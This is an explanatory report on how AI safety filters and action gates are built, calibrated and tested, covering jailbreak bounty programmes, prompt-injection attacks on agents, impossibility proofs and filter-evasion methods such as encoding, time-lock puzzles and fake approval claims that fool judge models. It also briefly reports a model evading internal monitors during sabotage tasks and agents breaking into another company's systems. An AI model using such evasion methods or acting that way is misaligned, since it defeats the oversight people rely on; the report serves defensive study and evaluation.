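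If k is zero, there is no k-th lowest score, and Ray's procedure blocks everything. The certificate still holds, but the assistant is useless. To avoid this, an operator with a 5 per cent target needs at least 19 known violations for a single action and 1,999 for a 100-step episode. Few operators will have that many genuine examples of a serious violation. Ray also proves a version that treats whole episodes as the units and does not divide the target by H, so 19 episodes can be enough, but this version makes the stronger assumption that whole episodes are exchangeable.

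Ray tried the method on 23 detectors, including open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers. Each detector scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were user tasks, counted as acceptable, and 35 were attackers' goals, counted as violations. Ray split the items in half at random 500 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other. At the 5 per cent target, all 23 detectors had to block everything.

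Even a perfect detector would have blocked everything, because the method needs at least 19 violations and half of 35 is only 17 or 18. The result therefore can't be used to judge the detectors, and Ray rightly treats it as a reason to collect more violations.

The results at looser targets are more informative. At a 10 per cent target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 per cent of violations and blocked 78 per cent of acceptable items (confidence interval 66 to 90 per cent). With so few examples, the threshold was the lowest score among the calibration violations, so one low-scoring violation was enough to make the gate very strict. At a 20 per cent target, Gemma missed 14 per cent of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26 per cent, so the test does not confirm that it met the target.

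Some of the false blocks probably come from the test items. The detectors received only the instructions, without the context that would reveal an attacker, and some of the attackers' goals read like ordinary requests. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, the same procedure at the 10 per cent target gave a 7-billion-parameter detector a miss rate of 6 per cent and a false-block rate of only 3 per cent. Certifying a detector can therefore cause very few false blocks or a prohibitive number, depending on the violations it must catch.

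An operator needs to know a detector's false-block rate at the miss rate the bound requires, and the detector's headline accuracy is a poor guide to it. Developers often report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable item. Three of Ray's detectors had nearly the same area, about 0.81, yet their curves visibly differed at low false-block rates.

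### When a refusal changes the next proposal

The trade-off curve and the episode formula both assume that the gate's decisions don't affect later proposals. In a closed loop, they do. Ray proves that, in that case, test scores and logs from an agent running without a gate may not be enough to predict how safe the agent will be with one.

The proof uses two systems, A and B, that each make two proposals, and a detector that gives every action the same score. In both systems, the first proposal is a violation with some probability, say one half. If the gate allows it, the second proposal is always acceptable. If the gate blocks it, A's second proposal is still acceptable, but B's is a violation with probability one half.

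Without a gate, systems A and B produce logs with identical statistics, and the detector performs the same on both. With a gate that blocks the first proposal and allows the second, A never commits a violation, but B commits one in half of its episodes. Making B safe requires blocking the second proposal too, which doubles the expected number of acceptable actions blocked, from 0.5 to 1. The operator cannot tell which system is running from any number of ungated logs, because the systems differ only after a refusal. To find out, the operator has to run the agent with the gate on. Ray did this with a real agent and found some attacks that succeeded only when the gate was active.

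This is consistent with Theorem 1, which covers every possible series of proposals but requires an error-free detector. With such a detector, the gate would also block B's second violation. Feedback can break the bound by steering the agent towards actions that the detector misjudges. It can undermine a conformal certificate in the same way if violations after a refusal receive lower scores than those in the calibration sample.

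The score of a refused proposal can also help the gate judge the next one. In another of Ray's models, the first proposal gets a high score 40 per cent of the time and a low score otherwise. If the gate blocks it, the agent tries once more, and the second proposal always gets a low score. The second proposal is a violation 60 per cent of the time if the first scored high, but only 2 per cent of the time if the first scored low. A gate that uses only the current score treats the two cases alike.

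Ray calculated how few acceptable proposals a gate can block while keeping the risk in this model at 5 per cent. A gate that remembers the first score blocks 0.55 per episode on average, while a gate that applies one threshold throughout each episode blocks 1.14. This is a reason to have a cooldown when the detector makes mistakes, since being stricter after a suspicious proposal catches violations that the detector would otherwise miss.

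### How good can a detector of content be?

The Neyman–Pearson limit takes the detector's information as given. Other proofs address whether anyone could build a nearly perfect detector of harmful content. Their conclusions sound much more pessimistic but are usually narrower than they sound, and they depend heavily on whether the gate may over-block.

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, if a program sends a forbidden email after a long calculation, predicting the email means predicting whether the calculation halts. Ray's proof about checking rule sets involves the same obstacle.

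*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies the theorem to AI agents that write and run code. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, correctly concludes that no analysis can determine in general whether such a program will comply with a policy. But the theorem rules out only a checker that never misses a violation and never blocks a harmless program. A checker can avoid missing any violation by allowing only the programs it can prove harmless. It will block some harmless programs, but it doesn't have to block everything.

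McCann proposes a different way around the problem, which is effectively an action gate, though not called one. Programs must declare each effect they request as structured data, and a gate checks the declaration. The gate can easily check whether a transfer of 400 dollars would exceed the daily cap, no matter how complicated the program that requested it.

McCann also extends the impossibility to filters that check one output at a time, but the theorem gives less support for this extension. An email is a finite text, and judging it does not require predicting what a program will do. Judging it is difficult because, as McCann also notes, nobody has an exact definition of terms such as "private" or "harmful" for ordinary language. The lack of exact definitions makes errors likely but does not prove that they are unavoidable.

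Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, also begin with Rice's theorem, and acknowledge that it does not strictly apply when inputs and outputs have a maximum length. They therefore prove a second result that holds even with such limits. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any code a user specifies, and that the user can decode it. A forbidden text is just as harmful in code, so the filter should block the coded version too. But any text could be the coded form of a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the output, and has no information about which codes the user has, must therefore permit every output or none.

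This result does not apply to a filter that blocks everything, which is the only way a filter of this kind can never miss. But the standard is very strict. It counts a text as forbidden if some user could decode it into something forbidden, even if the model encoded nothing, so a filter should block even "good morning". Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover a filter that reads the user's request along with the answer.

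They also consider a gate that allows only answers from a pre-approved list. This limits what one answer can convey, but harmless answers to separate requests can still add up to something harmful because the gate has no check across requests. If the list has only two answers, each reply conveys at most one bit of information, apart from anything its timing reveals. A cap on the number of replies would then limit the total leak without anyone having to judge the content.

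Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion through cryptography in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they show how to construct a model, along with harmful prompts that such a filter cannot distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which nobody can open without a set amount of computation. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to open but the filter does not.

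On the trade-off curve, this is as bad as a detector can get. If a filter cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, it blocks both at practically the same rate, so its miss rate and false-block rate add up to about 100 per cent. If it misses only 1 per cent of the harmful prompts, it blocks about 99 per cent of the innocent ones. The theorem does not rule out filters that over-block, because Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept most innocent prompts, a condition meant to exclude the filter that rejects everything.

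Other theorems in the same work cover filters that rewrite prompts, and output filters that run longer than the model. Two more cover all prompt filters of practical speed, but assume that the model cooperates with malicious users. Each proof constructs a particular model on which filters fail. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main theorem may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly foreshadowed real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

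That warning is fair, and the theorems rule out any method of building filters that works for every untrusted model. But they do not show that filters must fail on the models now in use. They also do not affect the daily cap, because a payment gate reads the same amount and recipient that the bank will act on, whatever the prompt contained.

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, presented the proof in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

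Vassilev adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any checker, there is a true statement that the checker can never verify. In the preprint's proof, the statement is that every program that outputs a certain prompt x is longer than n bits. Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for some very large n. A program far shorter than n bits could then search through prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt. This would contradict the verified statement.

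But this statement is about how far anyone can compress the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without settling that. In the proof, x even comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem also applies to the checker of a gate that blocks every prompt, yet no prompt gets past that gate, so NIST's conclusion is false for it. The proof also does not show that more permissive gates must fail, because it never derives a prompt that evades the guardrails from the unverifiable statement.

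NIST's practical advice, which does not depend on the proof, is to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails in response, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when a prompt succeeds. Some ways of limiting damage, such as the daily cap, do not require judging content.

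## Tests of output filters

An operator can learn how often a particular detector errs on a particular model's text only through tests, not from theorems about detectors. Some of the most detailed public tests come from Anthropic, which attacked its own filters and paid outsiders to do the same. These tests cover only information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On that subject, the filters did far better than the impossibility results might suggest.

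### How a filter works

Many filters check the user's prompt before the model answers, and if they flag it, the model writes nothing. Others check only the answer, so they cannot tell whether "Use twice as much and keep it cooler" is advice about bread dough or about a nerve agent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer. It first judges the prompt alone, then judges the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing.

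Chatbots usually display an answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A filter that preserves this feature has to classify unfinished text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained an output detector that estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user can already have read everything displayed so far. A detector that flags a harmful answer only at its last line therefore blocks almost none of it.

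Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so developers run a lighter detector first and send only what it flags to a better one. False alarms at the first stage do little damage because they lead to another check instead of a refusal. But the second detector can't catch violations that the first one misses, so if the first misses 3 per cent of violations, the two together miss at least 3 per cent.

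In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) used a slightly different cascade to find prompts in which users ask for help with cyberattacks. Its low-compute detector is a probe, a small classifier whose inputs are the model's activations, the numbers the model computes anyway while processing text. The cascade passes prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and refers the rest to a language model. Referring 8 per cent of prompts gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

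Sharma and colleagues chose the filter's thresholds by first limiting how many harmless conversations it could refuse. For example, on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, they allowed the refusal rate to rise by at most half a percentage point over the rate without the filter. Within such limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks. Ray instead fixes the miss rate and accepts the resulting false-block rate. Sharma and colleagues' method is understandable for a commercial product, but it does not guarantee a limit on the miss rate.

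### Constitutional Classifiers, January 2025

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language for which content to allow and which to block. Sharma and colleagues had language models write example prompts and answers of both kinds. They then translated, reworded and disguised the examples to make them more varied, and trained the detectors on the result.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a subject. The researchers reason that an amateur trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers and cannot recognise a wrong one, so an occasional leak is much less useful than a reliable method.

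In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions from a filtered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part. Another language model graded the answers, counting one as a success if it had at least half the detail given by a model without refusal training. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417) and filed 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

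This filter also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its success is weak evidence about any filter that a company would deploy.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more permissive filter. They trained smaller detectors, narrowed the subject to chemical weapons, and greatly expanded the list of permitted content. They used a program to assemble attacks, kept those that worked on a model without refusal training, and tested the filter on 5,681 that used techniques absent from the detectors' training data. Of these, 86 per cent succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when only its own training protected it, and fewer than 5 per cent succeeded when the filter was added. On 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

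That is a large improvement with modest drawbacks. But participants in the bounty programme attacked the other filter, which was too strict to deploy. The deployable filter was tested only against attacks prepared in advance, which nobody adapted in response to its refusals.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the first system, to see what each part contributed. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of these prompts, and refusal training lowered this only to 14 per cent. Adding the input detector reduced it to 2 per cent, and then adding the output detector reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is low probably because participants had altered the meaning of their questions to get them past the filter.

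The automated test of the permissive filter mostly treated an answer as blocked if the filter flagged it at any point. To find out how much a user would have read before the flag, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7 per cent. If only the output detector had intervened, they cut the answer off at the token where the detector fired. A language model judged 117 of these shortened answers to be harmful. Counting those as misses raises the share that may have got through from 3.3 to about 4.5 per cent.

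A bug in the bounty programme made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. The detector flagged the answer, but the system went on sending up to 128 more tokens, which it was only monitoring and not blocking.

Even a filter that lets some detailed answers through may stop an attacker from completing a long project. Sharma and colleagues consider a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95 per cent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 per cent of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant's results, they also assume that an attacker gets full answers for 60 per cent of steps and half-detailed ones for the rest. The chance of success at each step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of success is about 2 in a million, compared with about 8 per cent for someone using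 an unfiltered model.

Length helps the defender here because the attacker must succeed at every step, whereas in the episode formula a longer episode made a violation more likely because a single miss was enough. The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently and that a failed step cannot be retried. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real amateur could notice a mistake and ask again, so the exact figure of "2 in a million" deserves little trust.

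### Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported that separate input and output detectors can fail when a harmful request is scattered over parts of a long prompt that each look harmless, or when an answer makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt. Disguises of this general kind also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent normally, 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

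Bounty hunters attacked four designs, trying to get each to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Attack queries | Serious failures | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
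| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last design needs little computation because of the probe. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate detector with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger detector, and the final decision is based on a weighted average of the two scores. The errors of the probe and the larger detector are also more independent than those of two separate language models, which makes the second score more useful.

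Training a detector to judge unfinished answers is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may become harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards one half. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens that their probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the harmless beginning has little effect on training. They also average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

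With so few failures, the ranking in the table is uncertain. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but if queries are independent, there would still be one failure or none about 12 per cent of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design, which is better evidence that reading prompt and answer together helps. The comparison is still rough because the designs protected different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between campaigns.

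Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the newest design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants had also found none for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The newest design's clean record may therefore partly reflect the limits of the programme. Cunningham and colleagues thank two government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for attacking versions of the system, but do not report their results separately.

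These tests have no unfiltered baseline. The failure rate per query includes all the participants' probing and false starts, so it is not comparable with the earlier fall from 86 to under 5 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues' new design refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073 per cent refused by their own version of the older design. They compare their result with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, which makes the improvement look larger. The reduction in cost is much larger than the reduction in refusals. If the older design still added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1 per cent.

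The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the filter scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. This is a sensible way to count refusals before imposing them on users, but it leaves out the closed loop because it cannot show what users would ask after a refusal.

### A million exchanges

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter misses 5 per cent of harmful exchanges and blocks 0.1 per cent of acceptable ones. The filter then blocks about 1,000 acceptable exchanges and 9 or 10 harmful ones, so about 99 per cent of its blocks are mistakes.

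Catching more of the harmful exchanges barely changes the proportion of blocks that are correct. A filter that caught every harmful exchange would make 10 correct blocks instead of an average of 9.5. Halving the false-block rate would still leave 500 wrong blocks, about 98% of all blocks. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

The filter may still be worth having, since it reduces the expected number of harmful answers from 10 to 0.5, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be none. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful answer gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Unless something limits the number of attempts, a user can keep retrying, with another chance of getting a harmful answer each time.

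Because most blocks are mistakes, the response to a block should be mild. Withholding one answer is defensible, but closing the user's account would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one, assuming every exchange came from a different person.

Wrong blocks may also be concentrated among a small group of users. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of all exchanges, and all of those blocks fall on the 1 per cent of exchanges that concern chemistry, people asking about chemistry face a false-block rate of 10 per cent. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

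### Weaker models and other responses

Handing a flagged request to a weaker model makes false positives less harmful to users. In the example, a thousand innocent users would get a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer, so the operator could set a lower threshold and catch more harm. The bound then depends on the weaker model, so fallback is a safe default only if that model lacks the dangerous knowledge or refuses to share it.

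Anthropic's biology classifiers for Fable 5 already work this way. In the change log of the model's system card, the safety report published with a release, Anthropic describes a similar change to its safeguards on frontier language model development. These now trigger fallback to an Opus model and are the same kind of safeguard as Fable 5's others.

OpenAI trained its model to refuse more widely for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The flag affects later requests, much as Ray's gate keeps an earlier score, but here the model does the refusing and may make mistakes. OpenAI also monitors all tool-using traffic from outside customers for misaligned behaviour, using a system modelled on its internal one, which alerts people who can stop the work.

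The Astra card also reports high refusal rates under jailbreak attacks. OpenAI ran those tests on the model alone, without the classifiers it uses in production, so the results cannot show how much the classifiers add.

The large developers also differ in what their first detector looks for. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a subject-matter detector that sends anything about biology to a check that needs more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak or of harmful content. Detecting a subject is easier, but it also escalates harmless requests, such as help with biology homework. The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google read only prompts, so they cannot react to the model's output.

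Such controls are no longer experimental. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. That rating measures availability, not how well a mechanism resists attack.

### Where filters fail

An exchange classifier reads one conversation at a time, so it cannot detect harm that arises only from a combination of conversations, each acceptable on its own. OpenAI addresses part of this problem with what it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. The Astra card describes tests of it on conversations about self-harm and violence.

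Filters also fail when the detector cannot interpret the text it receives. An exchange classifier helps if the missing information is in the prompt, but not if only the user has it, as in the case Glukhov and colleagues analysed. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on that reasoning being informative. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts, and Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when instructed to do so.

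Detectors also do worse on material unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores across tokens dilutes harmful passages. If harmful tokens score 1 and all others score 0, a prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages 0.5 when it is 200 tokens long, but only 0.01 when it is 10,000 tokens long. They therefore built probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch, which worked better on long prompts. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

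Sometimes a subject is unfamiliar to a detector because the designers left it out on purpose. The 2025 constitution for chemical weapons lists making counterfeit money among the things the detector should let through, because the detector was built for chemistry. The detector's miss rate of under 5 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often it would miss other crimes.

An assistant with a narrow purpose can avoid much of this difficulty by refusing anything outside it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber, 2026) describes a filter that compares each request and final answer with lists of what a particular assistant should and should not handle. A ride-booking assistant does not need to give medical advice, so the filter can block such advice without judging whether it is dangerous. On a benchmark the team built, the filter approved 4.7 per cent of the items it should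 have blocked, compared with 25.0 per cent for a general-purpose language model. Using only a list of permitted requests often blocked legitimate ones, because nobody can list them all in advance.

A detector can't stop harmful traffic that doesn't pass through it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the production safeguards were off at the time as part of OpenAI's testing procedure. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that these safeguards would have prevented the incident. That may be right, but it is the company's assessment of its own safeguards.

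A developer may also exempt some traffic on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a miss rate measured on Fable does not apply to Mythos. Ansari adds that the company running a model must cooperate, and that fine-tuning (further training by a customer) can remove safeguards inside the model, though controls on the provider's platform may survive.

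A filter that checks only prompts and answers misses the actions an agent takes in between. Pal and colleagues state that their filter does not inspect these actions. It could therefore approve a harmless final message from an agent that had already wrongly transferred money.

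## Tests of action gates on AI agents

Action gates cover the actions that output filters miss. Researchers have tested them mainly in simulated offices and customer-service desks, where the same agent can attempt the same tasks with and without a gate. The gate made the agent worse at its tasks in some of these tests and better in others.

### One call through a gate

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a flight she booked last week, but says she booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and after that only if the airline cancelled the flight, the passenger is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. The agent accepts her claim and proposes calling the cancellation tool with her reservation number.

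The example follows a task in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on its airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More*. The benchmark's cancellation tool checks little more than whether the reservation exists, so without a gate it cancels the booking and reports success, and nothing in the transcript looks wrong. Silent errors of this kind made up 78 per cent of the failures of the small model they tested.

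With a gate, the software that passes calls to tools intercepts the call before the tool runs. The gate looks up the reservation in the database, which holds the true booking date. It also checks the session history, because another rule forbids the agent to change a record it has not read in that session. A gate can allow a call, block it, replace it or ask a person, but Reddy and colleagues' gates only allow or block. Here the gate blocks the call, so the cancellation tool never runs. The agent receives the reason and can explain it to the customer. Gated agents handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while ungated agents did so in at most one of 16.

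Finally, the system records what happened. The record must keep refused proposals separate from committed actions, as Reddy and colleagues' experiment shows. The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's recorded calls in a fresh copy of the database, without the gate. A refused cancellation could have gone through during the replay, so the researchers removed refused calls before scoring. Investigators would still want a record of the refused calls, because a series of refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

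If Reddy and colleagues' gate crashes, the call goes ahead. This prevents needless refusals, but it makes any guarantee of bounded outcomes only as reliable as the gate's code. A guarantee also requires the gate and the tool to act on the same data. If another program changes the reservation between the check and the cancellation, the gate's approval is based on outdated data.

### Fixed rules and model judges

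Developers can write the check as a fixed rule or leave it to a model. AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, takes the first approach. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement action. For the assistant's daily cap, the trigger would be a proposed transfer, the predicate would test whether the transfer would exceed the cap, and the enforcement action would be to block it.

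According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and all hazardous actions by agents controlling robots. Each rule took only milliseconds to check. The 100 per cent score depends on the test as well as the rules, because it means that somebody had written a rule for every hazard that came up.

Those rules are hard to write because companies keep their policies in prose. The same survey describes a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Although 96 per cent of the translations were grammatical, only 25 per cent had the right meaning, and a gate built on a wrong translation will consistently enforce the wrong rule.

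*Think Before You Act* (2026) gives an example from a telephone company's help desk, where a language model was converting the troubleshooting policy into checks. The check for turning on roaming when customers travel also passed if the customer was not travelling, so it could pass when nobody had asked about travel. The researchers had to tell the model explicitly not to treat a condition nobody had discussed as ruled out.

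Some requirements take judgement to check, such as whether the customer really agreed to a change. The gate in *Think Before You Act* therefore uses code to check dates and amounts in the tools' records, and a small model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5 per cent or less.

In a test on 50 airline tasks, each attempted once, a GPT-4.1 agent succeeded on 50 per cent without a gate, 57 per cent with the judge alone, 68 per cent with the code alone, and 72 per cent with both. The last two results differ by only two tasks, so there is little evidence that adding the judge to the code improved the results.

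The researchers also tested a placebo gate, which sent back every database change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. GPT-4.1 did no better with the placebo than without a gate. But with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, a similar placebo helped as much as the full gate, so the benefit for that agent may have come entirely from a second round of reasoning rather than from the gate's verdicts. More gate experiments should include this control, since few currently do.

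Unlike a running total, a judge is also vulnerable to manipulation, because it reads text that an attacker may have influenced. Ray took 35 violations from AgentDojo, added one short sentence to each claiming prior approval, and had 11 judges score them again. Eight of the judges missed significantly more violations than before. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23 to 80 per cent.

A detector built for another purpose may also work poorly as an action gate. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, caught 85 per cent of the violations in Ray's small hand-made set of tool calls, but only 54 per cent of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo. In both tests, it blocked about one in ten acceptable items.

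### An agent under attack

Ray then used judge models as gates between an agent and its tools. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model working on AgentDojo's tasks, ran 949 episodes each with no gate, a strict gate and a lighter gate. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge and blocked any call that scored 0.5 or more. The lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.7.

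| | No gate | Lighter gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls stopped | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate cut successful attacks by about 90%. The lighter gate cut them from 45 to 30, but this reduction was not statistically significant once Ray allowed for differences between the four groups of tasks.

Most of the tasks lost to the strict gate were in the largest group, 560 episodes of general office work, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate stopped 85 per cent of calls there, and task success fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent, a loss of about 57 tasks. In the other three groups, which covered banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, it prevented 41 attacks, with a loss of about 13 tasks. An operator who could tell in advance where attacks were likely to work could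 use the gate only there, and would get nearly all of the protection while losing far fewer tasks. But nobody knew where attacks would work before the experiment, and a stronger attack might have worked on the office tasks as well.

A judge's performance on a fixed list of examples also poorly predicted how well it worked as a gate. Ray ran Gemma-2-9B, the reference model from the fixed-list tests, as a gate at three thresholds on the banking and Slack tasks. None of the thresholds reduced attacks significantly. On the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35 per cent of calls but cut successful attacks only from 12 to 9, while task success fell from 41 to 33 per cent.

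Ray reran the 389 episodes in the three vulnerable groups and compared each gated episode with the same episode without a gate, to find attacks that succeeded only when a gate was present. For the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 5 only when it was present. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22, so it seems to have caused about three-quarters as many successful attacks as it prevented. Ray's explanation is that a refusal changes what the agent does next, and the agent ends up carrying out an attack.

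That reading is probably too strong, because identical runs also differed. On the same 389 episodes, the strict gate let through 4 attacks in the first run and 9 in the rerun, while the ungated agent's count fell from 45 to 38. Some of the attacks that appeared only with a gate would probably also have appeared in a second ungated run. Repeating the ungated condition and counting the attacks that appeared or disappeared between runs would show how many. A refusal can change an agent's next step, but the counts of 5 and 22 do not measure how often it creates an attack.

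### Rules that raised task success

Reddy and colleagues' gates, by contrast, helped the agent complete more tasks. The researchers wrote four rules for the airline tasks, covering cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and reading a record before changing it. GPT-4o mini attempted each of 50 tasks five times. Its success rate was 29.6 per cent without the rules and 42.0 per cent with them, and the share of tasks completed on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A second experiment, with 15 new attempts at each task, found almost the same improvement in success rate.

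Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a rule fired at least once, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24 tasks, success rose by 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

This result differs from Ray's partly because the two benchmarks define success differently. τ²-bench compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, and blocking it gives the agent another chance to complete the task correctly. In AgentDojo, the attacker's goal is separate from the user's task, so stopping the attack does little to help complete that task, while every needless refusal can obstruct it.

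The gates also differed greatly in how often they were wrong. The cancellation rule fired 161 times in Reddy and colleagues' audit and was right every time. Ray's strict judge stopped most of the agent's calls, including 85 per cent of those on tasks where no attack ever succeeded.

A rule is not this precise just because it is fixed. The baggage rule was also fixed, and 40 of its 42 refusals blocked changes that the correct solution required. When Reddy and colleagues removed rules one at a time from a set of five, only removing the cancellation rule lowered the success rate. The other four had blocked some real violations, but the agent completed slightly more tasks when any one of them was removed.

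Part of the gain may come from the explanation that accompanies each refusal, since it is useful for the agent to know, for example, that a reservation is too old to cancel. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the block.

Their result also depends on the tools accepting forbidden requests. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already reject most forbidden changes. Adding gates there reduced the agent's successes from 40 to 37 out of 64 attempts, largely because a programming error blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. When an operator can build the rule into the tool, that is usually better, because the rule then also covers any other program that uses the tool.

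GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also benefited, though the evidence is weaker. Its success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment. They also wrote their rules for the same tasks they used to test them, so new tasks under the same policy would be a better test.

### Safe actions do not make a safe task

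Blocking a bad action leaves the agent with an unfinished task. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent met repeated refusals and failed all five attempts.

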